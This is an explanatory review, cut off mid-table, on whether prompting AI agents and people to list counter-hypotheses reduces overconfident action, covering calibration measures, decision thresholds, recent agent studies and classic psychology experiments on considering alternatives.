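# Does asking AI agents for counter-hypotheses reduce overconfident action?

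## What the question asks and how an answer is measured

A counter-hypothesis prompt tells a language model to say, before it commits, how its answer, diagnosis or plan could be wrong, or what else could explain the evidence (the counter-hypothesis). For example, a programmer can add one line telling a coding assistant to name two other causes of an error before it edits anything. The idea comes from psychology. In *Reasons for Confidence*, by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people wrote down reasons against their own answers to quiz questions.

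An agent is a language model that works in steps and uses tools to act on an environment, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Its mistakes can therefore do more harm than a chatbot's. If a chatbot guesses wrongly why a server is down, the reader can ignore it, but an agent that makes the same guess may already have restarted the server. Doctors call this pattern premature closure, which means committing to a conclusion before the available information supports it. Asking for a counter-hypothesis is meant to make the model slower to act on a wrong explanation by having it write down a rival one first.

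Asking an agent for counter-hypotheses could change its stated confidence, its accuracy or its actions. Suppose an agent is investigating why a web service keeps returning old data. It states 90% confidence that the cause is a faulty cache (a store of saved copies) and prepares to wipe it. When asked for counter-hypotheses, it might lower its stated confidence to 60% but still wipe the cache. It might find the true cause, a timing fault. Or it might leave the cache alone and run a test. Confidence, accuracy and action can each change without the others, so a study that measures only one cannot show what happened to the other two. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that ordinary question-answering tests cannot check whether a model acts on what it says it believes, because the stated belief and the scored answer come through the same channel.

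### Scoring stated confidence

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements turn out true. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, rain should fall on about 70% of them. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) uses that example and adds a toy data set small enough to work through by hand. An image classifier labels nine pictures as cat, dog or toad. It gets six right, with confidences of 0.58, 0.64, 0.70, 0.78, 0.83 and 0.85, and three wrong, with confidences of 0.51, 0.63 and 0.92.

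Overconfidence is the amount by which the average stated probability of being right exceeds the share of answers that are right. The nine confidences average 0.72 and the share right is 0.67, so the classifier is overconfident by five percentage points. Real agents can be much more overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports gaps of 13 to 38 points on one set of command-line tasks.

A single average can hide errors that cancel. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by working group by group. In the standard form, which Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out, one sorts the answers into equal-width bands of confidence, takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and share right in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. Five bands, two of them empty, give this for the nine pictures:

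| Confidence band | Answers | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

The weighted average is 0.104, where 0 would be perfect. That is about twice the overconfidence figure, because ECE counts gaps in both directions and the classifier is underconfident in the middle band. Using ten bands instead of five raises the ECE of the same nine answers to about 0.18, so ECE values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

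The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. An answer that is right at 0.85 adds 0.15² = 0.02 to the total, while the one that is wrong at 0.92 adds 0.92² = 0.85. The nine answers average 0.22, and that one confident mistake accounts for over 40% of the total. Koriat and colleagues note that guessing at random between two answers and always saying 0.5 scores 0.25. The expected score is lowest when the stated probability equals the actual chance of being right. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, saying 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24, and saying 0.9 gives 0.33.

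Discrimination is how well a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Unlike the three measures so far, it depends on the order of the stated numbers, not their level. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Six right and three wrong answers make 18 pairs, and the order is correct in 11, so the AUROC is 11/18, or 0.61. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

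A model can do very well on one of these measures and no better than chance on another. Pavlovic gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that sees ten pictures, seven of them cats, and answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong.

A high AUROC can also mislead. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) describes a toy world in which an agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A score based only on whether a task is hard reaches an AUROC of 0.90, but it cannot distinguish a good attempt at a given task from a bad one. Real data show a similar pattern. On a standard set of software repair tasks, a score based only on how often other models failed each task reached 0.92, while predictors based on the agent's actual work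 reached about 0.62. So if a counter-hypothesis prompt raises AUROC, the model may have found flaws in its own work or only recognized which tasks are hard.

### How a forgotten rival inflates the favourite

There is a simple arithmetical reason to expect the prompt to help. Go back to the web service that returns old data, and suppose that exactly three causes are possible: a faulty cache with weight 0.4, a wrong configuration with weight 0.2, and a timing fault with weight 0.4. The weights express how likely each cause was before anyone looked at the evidence. The evidence fits all three equally well. (These numbers, and the payoffs and patches further on, are invented for illustration.)

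Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by how well that cause predicts the evidence, then divides by the total over all the causes considered. Since the evidence fits every cause equally, that factor cancels:

probability of cache = weight of cache ÷ sum of the weights of all causes considered

With all three causes on the list, the cache gets 0.4/1.0 = 0.40. An agent that forgets the timing fault divides by 0.6 and gets 0.67. The cache's share rises without any extra evidence against the other causes, because the timing fault's weight is spread over the causes that remain.

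Suppose the prompt makes the agent name a rival, but a far-fetched one with weight 0.02. The cache hypothesis then gets a probability of 0.4/0.62 = 0.65. The agent has followed the instruction, but its confidence has hardly changed, and it shouldn't change much for such a weak rival. The prompt's effect therefore depends on whether the model comes up with the rival that deserves more weight.

Human judgment shows a related pattern. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. On their account, the judged probability of a hypothesis is its support divided by the combined support for it and the alternative, and splitting the alternative into named parts lowers the hypothesis's judged probability. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (reprinted in 2012), showed people diagrams of reasons why a car fails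 to start, some with whole branches removed. Every diagram had a branch for "all other problems", which could have covered the missing causes. Both students and experienced garage mechanics gave too little weight to what the diagrams left out.

Language models may overlook rival hypotheses for reasons specific to them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) relays one account, in which training a model towards the answers people prefer leads it to ignore alternatives that could be correct and so concentrate probability on its top answer.

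But a model's stated probabilities may not follow the division above. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports a test in which exactly one of three labels applied and the researchers asked about each label separately. Coherent answers would sum to 1. One system, Jev, gave answers that summed to 1.14 on average and exceeded 1 on 159 of 160 items, which is the pattern seen in people. Another, Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 0.71. If a model's probabilities do not sum to 1, naming a rival hypothesis could lower the favourite's probability too much, too little or not at all.

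### When a probability is high enough to act on

Whether a drop from 0.67 to 0.40 matters depends on what the agent stands to gain and lose. Let G be the gain from acting when the diagnosis is right, L the loss from acting when it is wrong, and 0 the value of doing nothing. If p is the probability of being right, acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. That is above zero when

p > L/(G + L)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. With G = 2 and L = 3, it is 3/5 = 0.6. The agent that forgot the timing fault puts the probability at 0.67, so it wipes the cache and expects to gain 0.33. With the full list, the probability is 0.40, and wiping the cache loses 1.0 on average. Listing the timing fault stops the agent from acting, but listing the far-fetched rival does not, because the probability is then 0.65, still above the threshold.

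The same arithmetic can produce a backfire, in which the prompt leaves confidence, accuracy or action worse than no prompt would. Suppose the cache and the configuration really were the only possible causes, so 0.67 was correct. The prompt makes the agent invent a third cause and give it a weight of 0.3. The agent's confidence that the cache is the cause drops to 0.4/0.9 = 0.44, and it holds back from a repair that was worth making.

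Pauker and Kassirer derived this threshold for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. With B as the gain G and H as the loss L, this equals the earlier L/(G + L). *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* illustrates how much the threshold can vary. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy.

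AI researchers use the same rule in other notation. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, give 1 point for a right answer and subtract λ for a wrong one, so a model should answer only when its confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, choose the threshold first and derive the penalty from it, so a model that should answer only when more than 90% confident must lose nine points for each mistake. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) sets the payoffs at 1 − τ for a right answer and −τ for a wrong one, which makes the threshold τ. It also warns that such a rule gives a model a reason to hold back when unsure but does not ensure that the model knows its chance of being right.

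Djulbegovic and colleagues stress that the medical threshold applies when no further test is available. That assumption deserves more attention for agents, which can often run one. Suppose a test lowers the payoff by 0.3 and shows for certain whether the cache is at fault. Testing first then has an expected payoff of 2p − 0.3, since the agent acts only if the diagnosis is right. That is better than acting at once whenever p is below 0.90, and better than doing nothing whenever p is above 0.15. The agent should therefore test at both 0.67 and 0.40, so overlooking the rival hypothesis no longer changes whether it acts. When tests lower the payoff only slightly, a counter-hypothesis prompt is useful mainly for suggesting what to test.

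### Uniform and differential shift

If the prompt lowers an agent's confidence, the change could be useful or nearly worthless, depending on which cases it affects. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a uniform shift, which lowers confidence equally in right and wrong cases, from a differential shift, which lowers it more in the wrong ones. The coding agents in its tests greatly overestimated their success.

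Suppose an agent rates 100 patches (proposed code changes), 30 of them correct, and accepts every patch it rates above 0.6. G is still 2 and L is still 3.

| Ratings | Accepted | Payoff | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 0.75 (no prompt) | 100 | −150 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.413 | 0.5 |
| All 0.55 (uniform shift) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.273 | 0.5 |
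| Correct 0.65, wrong 0.50 (differential shift) | 30 | +60 | 0.245 | 0.455 | 0.212 | 1.0 |
| All 0.30 (the true average) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.5 |

Without the prompt, the agent accepts every patch, gaining 2 on each of the 30 good ones and losing 3 on each of the 70 bad ones, for a total of −150. After the uniform shift, it accepts nothing and scores 0. A rule of never accepting a patch would also score 0 without using a language model, yet the 150-point improvement could easily be reported as a success. After the differential shift, the agent accepts exactly the 30 good patches and scores 60.

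Overconfidence is nearly the same in the two middle rows, although their payoffs differ by 60. ECE is worst for the agent that makes every decision correctly, because that agent gives 0.65 to patches that are always right and 0.50 to patches that are always wrong. The Brier score also places it slightly behind an agent that rates every patch 0.30 and accepts none. Of these measures, only AUROC ranks it first. A study that reports only better calibration has therefore not shown that anyone should use the prompt. It is also worth checking in each case whether subtracting a constant from the old ratings would have had the same effect.

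However, a uniform shift in confidence can sometimes improve decisions. If the agent had initially rated correct patches 0.80 and wrong ones 0.70, it would have accepted all of them. Lowering every rating by 0.15 would then put the correct patches at 0.65 and the wrong ones at 0.55, on either side of the threshold, and the payoff would again be +60. The shift would help because the agent already rated correct patches higher than wrong ones, and only its overall level of confidence was off.

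Something like this seems to have happened in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025). Models chose whether to accept each of nine coding contracts in turn. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, so the threshold was 0.5. The contracts were picked to let a model solve about half, so accepting all or none of them earned nothing on average. With experience of earlier contracts, some models, notably GPT 4.5 and the Claude Sonnet models, greatly increased their profits, but their AUROC rose only slightly. They earned more mostly by accepting fewer contracts, which raises profits only if a model is less likely to succeed at the contracts it declines than at those it accepts.

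### Whether models act on what they state

The patch example assumes that the agent compares its stated probability with the threshold and acts on the result. The evidence that agents do this is mixed. Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions roughly matched what their own estimates implied, and were poor because those estimates were too high. If that holds generally, a prompt that corrects a model's confidence should also correct its actions.

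Wang and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They raised the penalty for a wrong answer as high as 100 points, against 1 point for a right one. At that penalty, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. The models still answered almost everything, and their stated confidence did not change with the stakes. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made practically no difference. When the researchers instead used a formula to apply the threshold to the models' stated confidence, scores on a very hard exam improved for all ten models compared. But all ten stayed below zero, the score for never answering. On those questions, the models ignored their stated confidence, which was also far too high to be a safe guide.

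The two studies used different tasks, stakes and moments of asking (before attempting a contract in one, while answering a question in the other), and their models date from 2025 or earlier, so neither finding settles how a current agent behaves. A third result falls somewhere between them, in that the model's confidence affects its actions, but too weakly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, when given no confidence threshold, declines to answer half the time when its confidence is about 39%, and more often below that. When given an explicit threshold, the model adjusts to it but gives its own confidence too little weight, so a one-point rise in confidence offsets a rise of only about two thirds of a point in the threshold.

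Agents that move through an environment also show gaps between belief and action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes experiments in simple grid worlds and concludes that some failures come from how a model turns information into action rather than from missing information. A counter-hypothesis prompt seems poorly suited to those failures, since it gives the model more to consider without changing how it turns that into action. One remedy is to write the threshold into the instructions. The agent prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tells the model to rate how ambiguous a request is and to ask the user whenever the rating reaches a set value.

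Assigning a value of 0 to doing nothing ignores the drawbacks of holding back. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, found that models can recognise when a request needs clarification, yet still ask for clarification or try to change the terms when a justified action is already available. A prompt that raises doubt could make them do this more often.

The surest way to count both kinds of error is to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the prompt and compare what happens. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, did this for a related kind of interference, a second model that predicts failure and interrupts the agent in the middle of a task. An interruption can rescue a run that would have failed, or derail one that would have succeeded. If f is the share of runs that fail without interruption, r the share of those that it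 rescues, and d the share of the successful runs that it derails, then

change in success rate = f × r − (1 − f) × d

Interrupting the agent helps when its failure rate f is greater than d/(r + d), which has the same form as the action threshold. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the break-even failure rate was 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, and interrupting it helped a little. On question-answering tasks, where agents succeeded more than half the time, interrupting never helped, and it lowered one agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points. The predictor's AUROC was 0.94.

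That result carries over to counter-hypothesis prompts in at least one respect, because asking for rival explanations in the middle of a task also interrupts the agent and can disrupt one that was on the right track. A fair comparison must also allow for the extra work the prompt causes. Shi and Assunção recommend judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts, because a second try often succeeds by luck. An agent that reconsiders after listing rival explanations has had something close to a second try, so the agent without the prompt should get one too.

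## Experiments in which people listed reasons against their own answers

The first experiments on this idea controlled for the extra work of writing reasons. Koriat and colleagues had some people write a reason against their answer and others write the same amount in its favour. They suspected that overconfidence comes from selective search: someone who leans towards an answer searches memory for facts that support it and gives too little weight to facts against it. If so, asking for reasons against the answer should bring people's confidence closer to their actual accuracy, while asking for more support should have no effect.

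### The 1980 experiments

In the first experiment, 73 paid volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, they chose an answer and gave a probability between 0.5 and 1 that it was right. For another ten, they first had to list reasons for and against each answer in a four-cell table and rate the strength of every reason from 1 to 7. This took about three minutes a question. Five people left gaps or misused the probability scale, so the results cover the other 68.

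| Measure | No reasons | Reasons for and against | Significant at 5%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share right | 0.629 | 0.669 | no |
| Mean confidence | 0.720 | 0.697 | yes |
| Overconfidence | 0.091 | 0.028 | yes |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 | yes |
| Calibration index | 0.022 | 0.005 | yes |
| Resolution | 0.009 | 0.018 | no |

The calibration index is related to ECE and averages the squared gaps between confidence and the share of correct answers. A value of 0.022 corresponds to a typical gap of about 15 percentage points, and 0.005 to about 7. Resolution measures how much the share of correct answers varies across confidence levels, so higher is better.

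Overconfidence fell by more than two thirds. Koriat and colleagues called the calibration "one of the best we have ever observed". The improvement was about as large as two of them had achieved elsewhere by training people over eleven sessions, with feedback after each. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers that people gave a confidence of 0.9 or higher.

Confidence fell by only 2.3 points. Most of the fall in overconfidence came from a 4.0-point rise in the share of right answers. That rise could be chance, but if it is real, it is the more valuable part of the result, because it means people gave better answers as well as reporting lower confidence.

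The second experiment tested which kind of reason produced the effect. Two hundred people answered 30 questions in the ordinary way. For another 30, they chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then gave the probability that their answer was correct. One group wrote the best reason supporting its choice, a second wrote the best reason contradicting it, and a third wrote one of each. In the table, each arrow runs from the result on the ordinary questions to the result on the questions with reasons.

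| Group | People | Share right | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Calibration index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supporting | 66 | 0.624 → 0.622 | 0.722 → 0.716 | 0.098 → 0.094 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| Contradicting | 55 | 0.638 → 0.653 | 0.713 → 0.704 | 0.074 → 0.052 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| Both | 68 | 0.645 → 0.646 | 0.712 → 0.703 | 0.067 → 0.057 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

The improvement in the contradicting group's calibration index is the only statistically significant change in this table. The supporting group hardly changed, which counts against the idea that people do better simply because they work harder. People found it difficult to produce contradicting reasons. Eleven of the 66 people in the contradicting group wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. The researchers left them out of the table, but the improvement was still significant with them included.

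Koriat and colleagues had expected the "both" group to improve too, but they found that the contradicting reason its members wrote was seldom independent of the supporting one. Often it just qualified the supporting reason or cast some doubt on it. Because people in the first experiment had listed reasons before choosing, they also tested whether order mattered by having 44 more people write one reason for each answer before choosing. Calibration did not improve in that group either. They guessed that writing even one supporting reason triggers the bias, unless people must also list every contradicting reason they can find.

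That guess relies heavily on a small difference. The calibration index fell by 0.006 in the contradicting group and by the same amount in the "both" group. The researchers compared each group with its own earlier answers, not with the other group, and the same fall passed the significance test in one group but not in the other. The second experiment is decent evidence that a contradicting reason helps a little, but poor evidence that adding a supporting reason cancels the benefit. The null result with the 44 extra people gives the idea of cancellation some support.

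### Confidence followed the supporting reasons

In the first experiment, confidence was correlated with the strength of people's reasons supporting their chosen answer but, puzzlingly, not with the strength of their reasons opposing it. Among the 62 people who used the rating scale properly, the correlation between confidence and the strength of the first reason was 0.66 for reasons favouring the chosen answer and 0.39 for reasons against the rejected answer. It was 0.00 for reasons favouring the rejected answer and −0.02 for reasons against the chosen answer. Adding up the strengths of all the reasons gave similar results.

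If writing contradicting reasons improves calibration, one would expect a strong contradicting reason to lower confidence more than a weak one. Koriat and colleagues reply that the two findings rest on different comparisons. They suggest that having to write contradicting reasons makes people less confident in general, but that people still decide which answers to be surest of based on the reasons supporting them.

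The order of the steps may also explain part of the puzzle. People in this experiment listed their reasons before choosing, so someone who thought of a strong reason for Rome would usually choose Rome, and the reason then counted as a supporting one. Strong contradicting reasons would therefore be rare in the data, which would push their correlation with confidence towards zero. Some of the counter-evidence may have had its effect earlier, by changing people's answers, which would fit the rise in the share of correct answers. The second experiment could have tested this, because people there chose first, but it collected no strength ratings.

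Koriat and colleagues describe a general loss of confidence, which sounds as if confidence fell equally for all answers. They do not report average confidence separately for right and wrong answers, which would show whether it did, but resolution offers an indirect check. Subtracting a constant from every probability would keep the same answers grouped together, so it could not raise resolution. Resolution doubled in the first experiment, which suggests that confidence fell more for some answers than for others. However, the increase was not significant, and changed answers may explain some of it.

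The Brier score fell by 0.037, of which about 0.017 came from better calibration, 0.012 from more right answers and 0.009 from better resolution. Lowering every confidence rating by the same amount could have produced only the calibration part, a little under half of the gain. The rest would make the technique more useful than telling people to subtract a few points, but the experiment was too small to establish it.

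### Does the request only hint that people should lower their numbers?

*Categorical Confidence* (Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, 1983), which shares two authors with the 1980 paper, points out that people don't ordinarily list reasons against their own answers, so some may take the request as a hint to lower their confidence. They would then give lower numbers without getting any better at judging how much they know. People tend to be underconfident on easy questions, so anyone who had only learned to lower their confidence would become even more underconfident on those.

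Fischhoff and colleagues looked for a method that contained no such hint. They had 175 people sort 50 question cards into three to six piles by how sure they felt. People could move cards as often as they liked before giving each pile a probability. Their overconfidence was 0.120, compared with 0.121 among 48 people who had answered the same questions in the usual way. In a second run, with 59 people in small groups, it was 0.139. So careful attention to one's own confidence was not enough to correct it. But the sorting task involved neither a hint nor contradicting reasons, so its failure doesn't show which of the two was responsible for the 1980 result.

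Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report of the research programme that included the sorting study, offers two replies. One is that people ignore much plainer hints. Telling them that others like them are overconfident, or that they should feel free to answer 0.5 whenever they are guessing, has little effect. The report describes one group that had taken the message seriously, eight academics who studied probability judgment. They overcorrected and became underconfident, and they were still far from sensitive enough to how hard each question was. A hint should produce this pattern, which does not look much like the results of the first 1980 experiment.

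The other reply to the objection is an experiment by Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein that did not ask people for reasons. Some people judged whether a single proposed answer was true. Others saw the same question with a second possible answer, which should make them consider an alternative without suggesting that they should doubt themselves. The second group was less overconfident and better calibrated. This is only limited support, because showing two answers is the usual format, and people had already been overconfident with it. In another part of the study, people listed reasons for and against an answer and their calibration did not improve, so the study also failed to reproduce the effect that this reply defends.

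The 1980 data allow another check, which neither document makes. If the request for a contradicting reason acted as a hint, it should have affected everyone who had to write one, including the "both" group. Mean confidence fell by 0.009 in the contradicting group and the "both" group, and by 0.006 in the supporting group, which received no such hint. Any hint therefore had little effect on confidence. The contradicting group differed from the others in its share of correct answers, which rose by 1.5 points, a change well within what chance could produce.

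Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, call the 1980 results promising but hard to replicate, and cite papers from 1982 and 1992 as examples. They also describe an argument made by Juslin, Winman and Olsson in 2000 that overconfidence in quiz experiments can be explained without selective search. Researchers may pick unusually tricky questions, and people's confidence ratings contain random error. Even if a person's underlying sense of certainty is accurate, this error will push some ratings up, and the highest ones will tend to be too high. If these two factors fully explain overconfidence, listing reasons might still help, but not for the reason that Koriat and colleagues gave.

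### Considering the opposite

If the technique works only because it shows people what the experimenter wants, telling them bluntly to be as fair and unbiased as possible should work at least as well. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared the two approaches in two experiments. One was on biased assimilation, the tendency to read new evidence on a social issue as favouring the side one is already on. The other was on how people test an impression of someone's personality. The researchers got people to consider the opposite either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility stand out.

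In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the fairness instruction did. This is the best answer to the hint objection, because the fairness instruction made the experimenter's wishes explicit and still had less effect. However, Lord and colleagues studied how people weigh evidence and test a hypothesis, not how well their probabilities match the facts. That is partly an advantage for understanding agents, because choosing how to test a hypothesis is closer to action than stating a probability. The results also suggest that a general request to be careful is a poor substitute for naming a specific thing to consider.

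Those two experiments tested judgments about social issues and personalities. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested the method on experts at work. Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move toward a number they have just considered. An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 car mechanics and dealers, most of whom had over ten years in the trade. He asked whether a small dent was worth repairing given the car's value, and mentioned what he thought the car was worth. He said 2,800 German marks to half of the experts and 5,000 to the other half. Before giving an estimate, half of each group also had to give reasons against his price.

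| Price mentioned | Average estimate, no counterarguments | Average estimate after counterarguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap between the two | 1,043 | 347 |

Listing counterarguments removed two thirds of the gap. The participants were experienced and had the car in front of them, so the effect is not limited to students answering trivia questions.

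The wording of the request weakens the result, however. The experimenter introduced it by saying that a friend of his had thought the price too high (or, in the low-price group, too low). The experts who gave counterarguments had therefore also heard a second opinion that agreed with those arguments, which may have changed their estimates by itself. Mussweiler and colleagues consider a different social explanation, that a mechanic might not like to contradict a customer's high price until invited to. They reject it because the effect also appeared with the low price, where disagreeing wouldn't risk offending the customer. But the friend's opinion could still explain the effect in both groups, since it favoured a lower estimate in the high-price group and a higher one in the low-price group. They also found that experts who gave more arguments against the high price tended to give lower estimates,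 but the correlation (−0.39) did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they found no such link for the low price.

It is also unclear whether the estimates became more accurate. An independent expert thought the car would fetch 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and cost 4,500 if bought from one. Counterarguments brought both groups' estimates closer to 3,300 but moved the high-price group's estimates further from 4,500.

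A second study, with 31 students, addressed the social explanations by presenting the anchors as random. The students considered whether Chancellor Kohl's chance of winning the next German election was above or below an anchor of either 20% or 80%, and then gave their own estimate. They did the same for the chance that the opposition leader Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated as a candidate. Between the comparison and the estimate, some listed three arguments for the outcome, some listed three against it, and some listed none.

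Arguments for the outcome raised the estimates and arguments against it lowered them, whichever anchor the student had seen. But the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor estimates did not shrink significantly. The arguments seem to have shifted the estimates without weakening the anchor's effect, so they offset the anchor only when they happened to work in the opposite direction. This is tentative because there were so few students. If it is right, listing reasons against a claim will lower belief in it about as much when the belief was sound as when it was inflated, which is again a uniform shift. Mussweiler and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote, noting that considering the opposite can distort a judgment that was already accurate.

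### Whether the alternative has to be the opposite

The opposite is clear when a question has two possible answers or a price is either too high or too low, but a fault in a web service has many possible causes and no single opposite. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) proposed that people don't need to consider the opposite, because explaining any plausible alternative outcome leads them to imagine further alternatives, which corrects their judgment. They tested this in three experiments in which people explained either one or two hypothetical outcomes of an event. One experiment also had people explain the same outcome twice, which helps separate the effect of a second outcome from the effect of a second round of explaining.

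Their proposal suits diagnosis and debugging much better than a rule about opposites would. It depends on the alternative being plausible, because naming a far-fetched cause barely changes the odds that a faulty cache is to blame. The evidence is also indirect, since such experiments usually infer from people's final judgments that they thought of alternatives and do not observe the thinking.

Koriat and colleagues assumed that people consider both answers but collect the reasons unevenly. In Sieck and colleagues' option-fixation account, people settle on whichever answer feels more familiar, build an explanation of why it would be true, and scarcely consider the other one. That would explain why the "both" group in the 1980 study wrote contradicting reasons that merely qualified their supporting ones. It also implies a different remedy: having people judge the rival answer separately instead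 of listing objections to the favourite.

Sieck and colleagues gave 184 psychology students 30 questions on personal finance, each with one right answer and one wrong answer. Some students judged the two answers together. Others saw one answer at a time and gave the probability that it was true, as though they had not seen the other. The researchers calculated the second group's confidence by dividing the probability of the chosen answer by the sum of the two probabilities. For example, a student who gave 0.90 to the chosen answer and 0.45 to the other would have a confidence of 0.67.

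Separate judgments reduced confidence and overconfidence without significantly changing the share of correct answers. They also made confidence depend more on how tempting the wrong answer was. The researchers had paired each question with either a more or a less tempting wrong answer, based on how many of 4,024 high-school seniors had chosen it in an earlier survey. Among students who explicitly chose an answer, replacing the more tempting wrong answer with the less tempting one raised confidence by 0.67 standard deviations with separate judgments, but by only 0.15 with the usual method. So the procedure lowered confidence most on the questions that people were most likely to get wrong. This is stronger evidence than the 1980 experiments provide that confidence falls more for wrong answers than for right ones, although it compares only harder and easier questions.

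Nobody in this experiment had to argue against their own answer, so the procedure gave less of a hint than a request for contradicting reasons does. But the researchers calculated the lower confidence by division, and the students never stated it themselves. In about 60% of cases, the students who judged each answer separately still gave one of the two answers a probability of at least 75%.

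## Human experiments in which considering alternatives failed or made judgment worse

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that coming up with more reasons against an answer helped people less than coming up with fewer. They studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think you could have predicted an outcome once you know it. The usual remedy is to have people think of ways things could have turned out differently, which is very close to asking for counter-hypotheses.

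### Ten alternatives instead of two

Students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some were not told who won. Others read either that the British had won or that the Gurkhas had won, and then listed two or ten ways the losing side could have won. In the first experiment, 56 students estimated the probability that the losing side could have won. In the second, 79 students estimated how probable the winner's victory would have seemed if they had not known the result. The second experiment also had a group that learned the result but listed nothing.

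| Group | Experiment 1: chance of the losing side | Experiment 2: chance of the winning side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not told the result (rated either side) | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Told the result, listed nothing | no such group | 0.58 |
| Told the result, asked for 2 alternatives | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Told the result, asked for 10 alternatives | 0.24 | 0.68 |

Asking people for ten alternatives made the actual result seem more inevitable, even compared with listing nothing. The evidence that listing two alternatives helped is much weaker. In the second experiment, the figure for people who listed two was 0.54, which did not differ significantly from the 0.58 for those who listed nothing or the 0.48 for those who did not know the result.

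Sanna and colleagues attribute the backfire to how hard the task felt. In their account, people who struggle to think of other outcomes conclude that there cannot be many. Students asked for ten alternatives came up with only 6.7 on average in the first experiment and 8.8 in the second. In the second experiment, their typical difficulty rating was 6 out of 7, compared with 3 among students asked for two. The idea comes from *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (Schwarz, Bless and colleagues, 1991), in which people who recalled twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves less assertive than people who recalled six.

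Difficulty ratings correlated at 0.78 with the probability students gave to the actual result. But that correlation combines the two-alternative and ten-alternative groups, which differed on both measures, so it may mostly reflect the difference between the groups.

*Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight* (Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues, 2007) reviews several findings against a simpler explanation, that long lists are unconvincing because the tenth reason is usually worse than the second. In one study, people who read someone else's arguments found a long list more persuasive than a short one, while the people who wrote the lists did not. In another, everyone listed five alternatives, but some had to furrow their brows while doing it, which feels like mental effort, and this increased their hindsight bias.

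*Debiasing the hindsight bias* (Sanna and Schwarz, 2003) reports the most direct test, an experiment on the 2000 US presidential election. People predicted the popular vote the day before the election and tried to recall their predictions five weeks later, after Al Gore had conceded. Before recalling them, some people listed twelve ways Gore could have won. Some of this group then read that the task was extremely difficult and perhaps only possible for people who knew a lot about politics, and they rated their own political knowledge. They could then blame the difficulty on their own ignorance instead of on a lack of ways for Gore to win.

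| Group | Gore's lead as predicted | Gore's lead as recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed nothing | 4.45 points | 0.58 points |
| Listed 12 ways | 5.26 points | 0.61 points |
| Listed 12 ways, could blame own ignorance | 4.71 points | 7.52 points |

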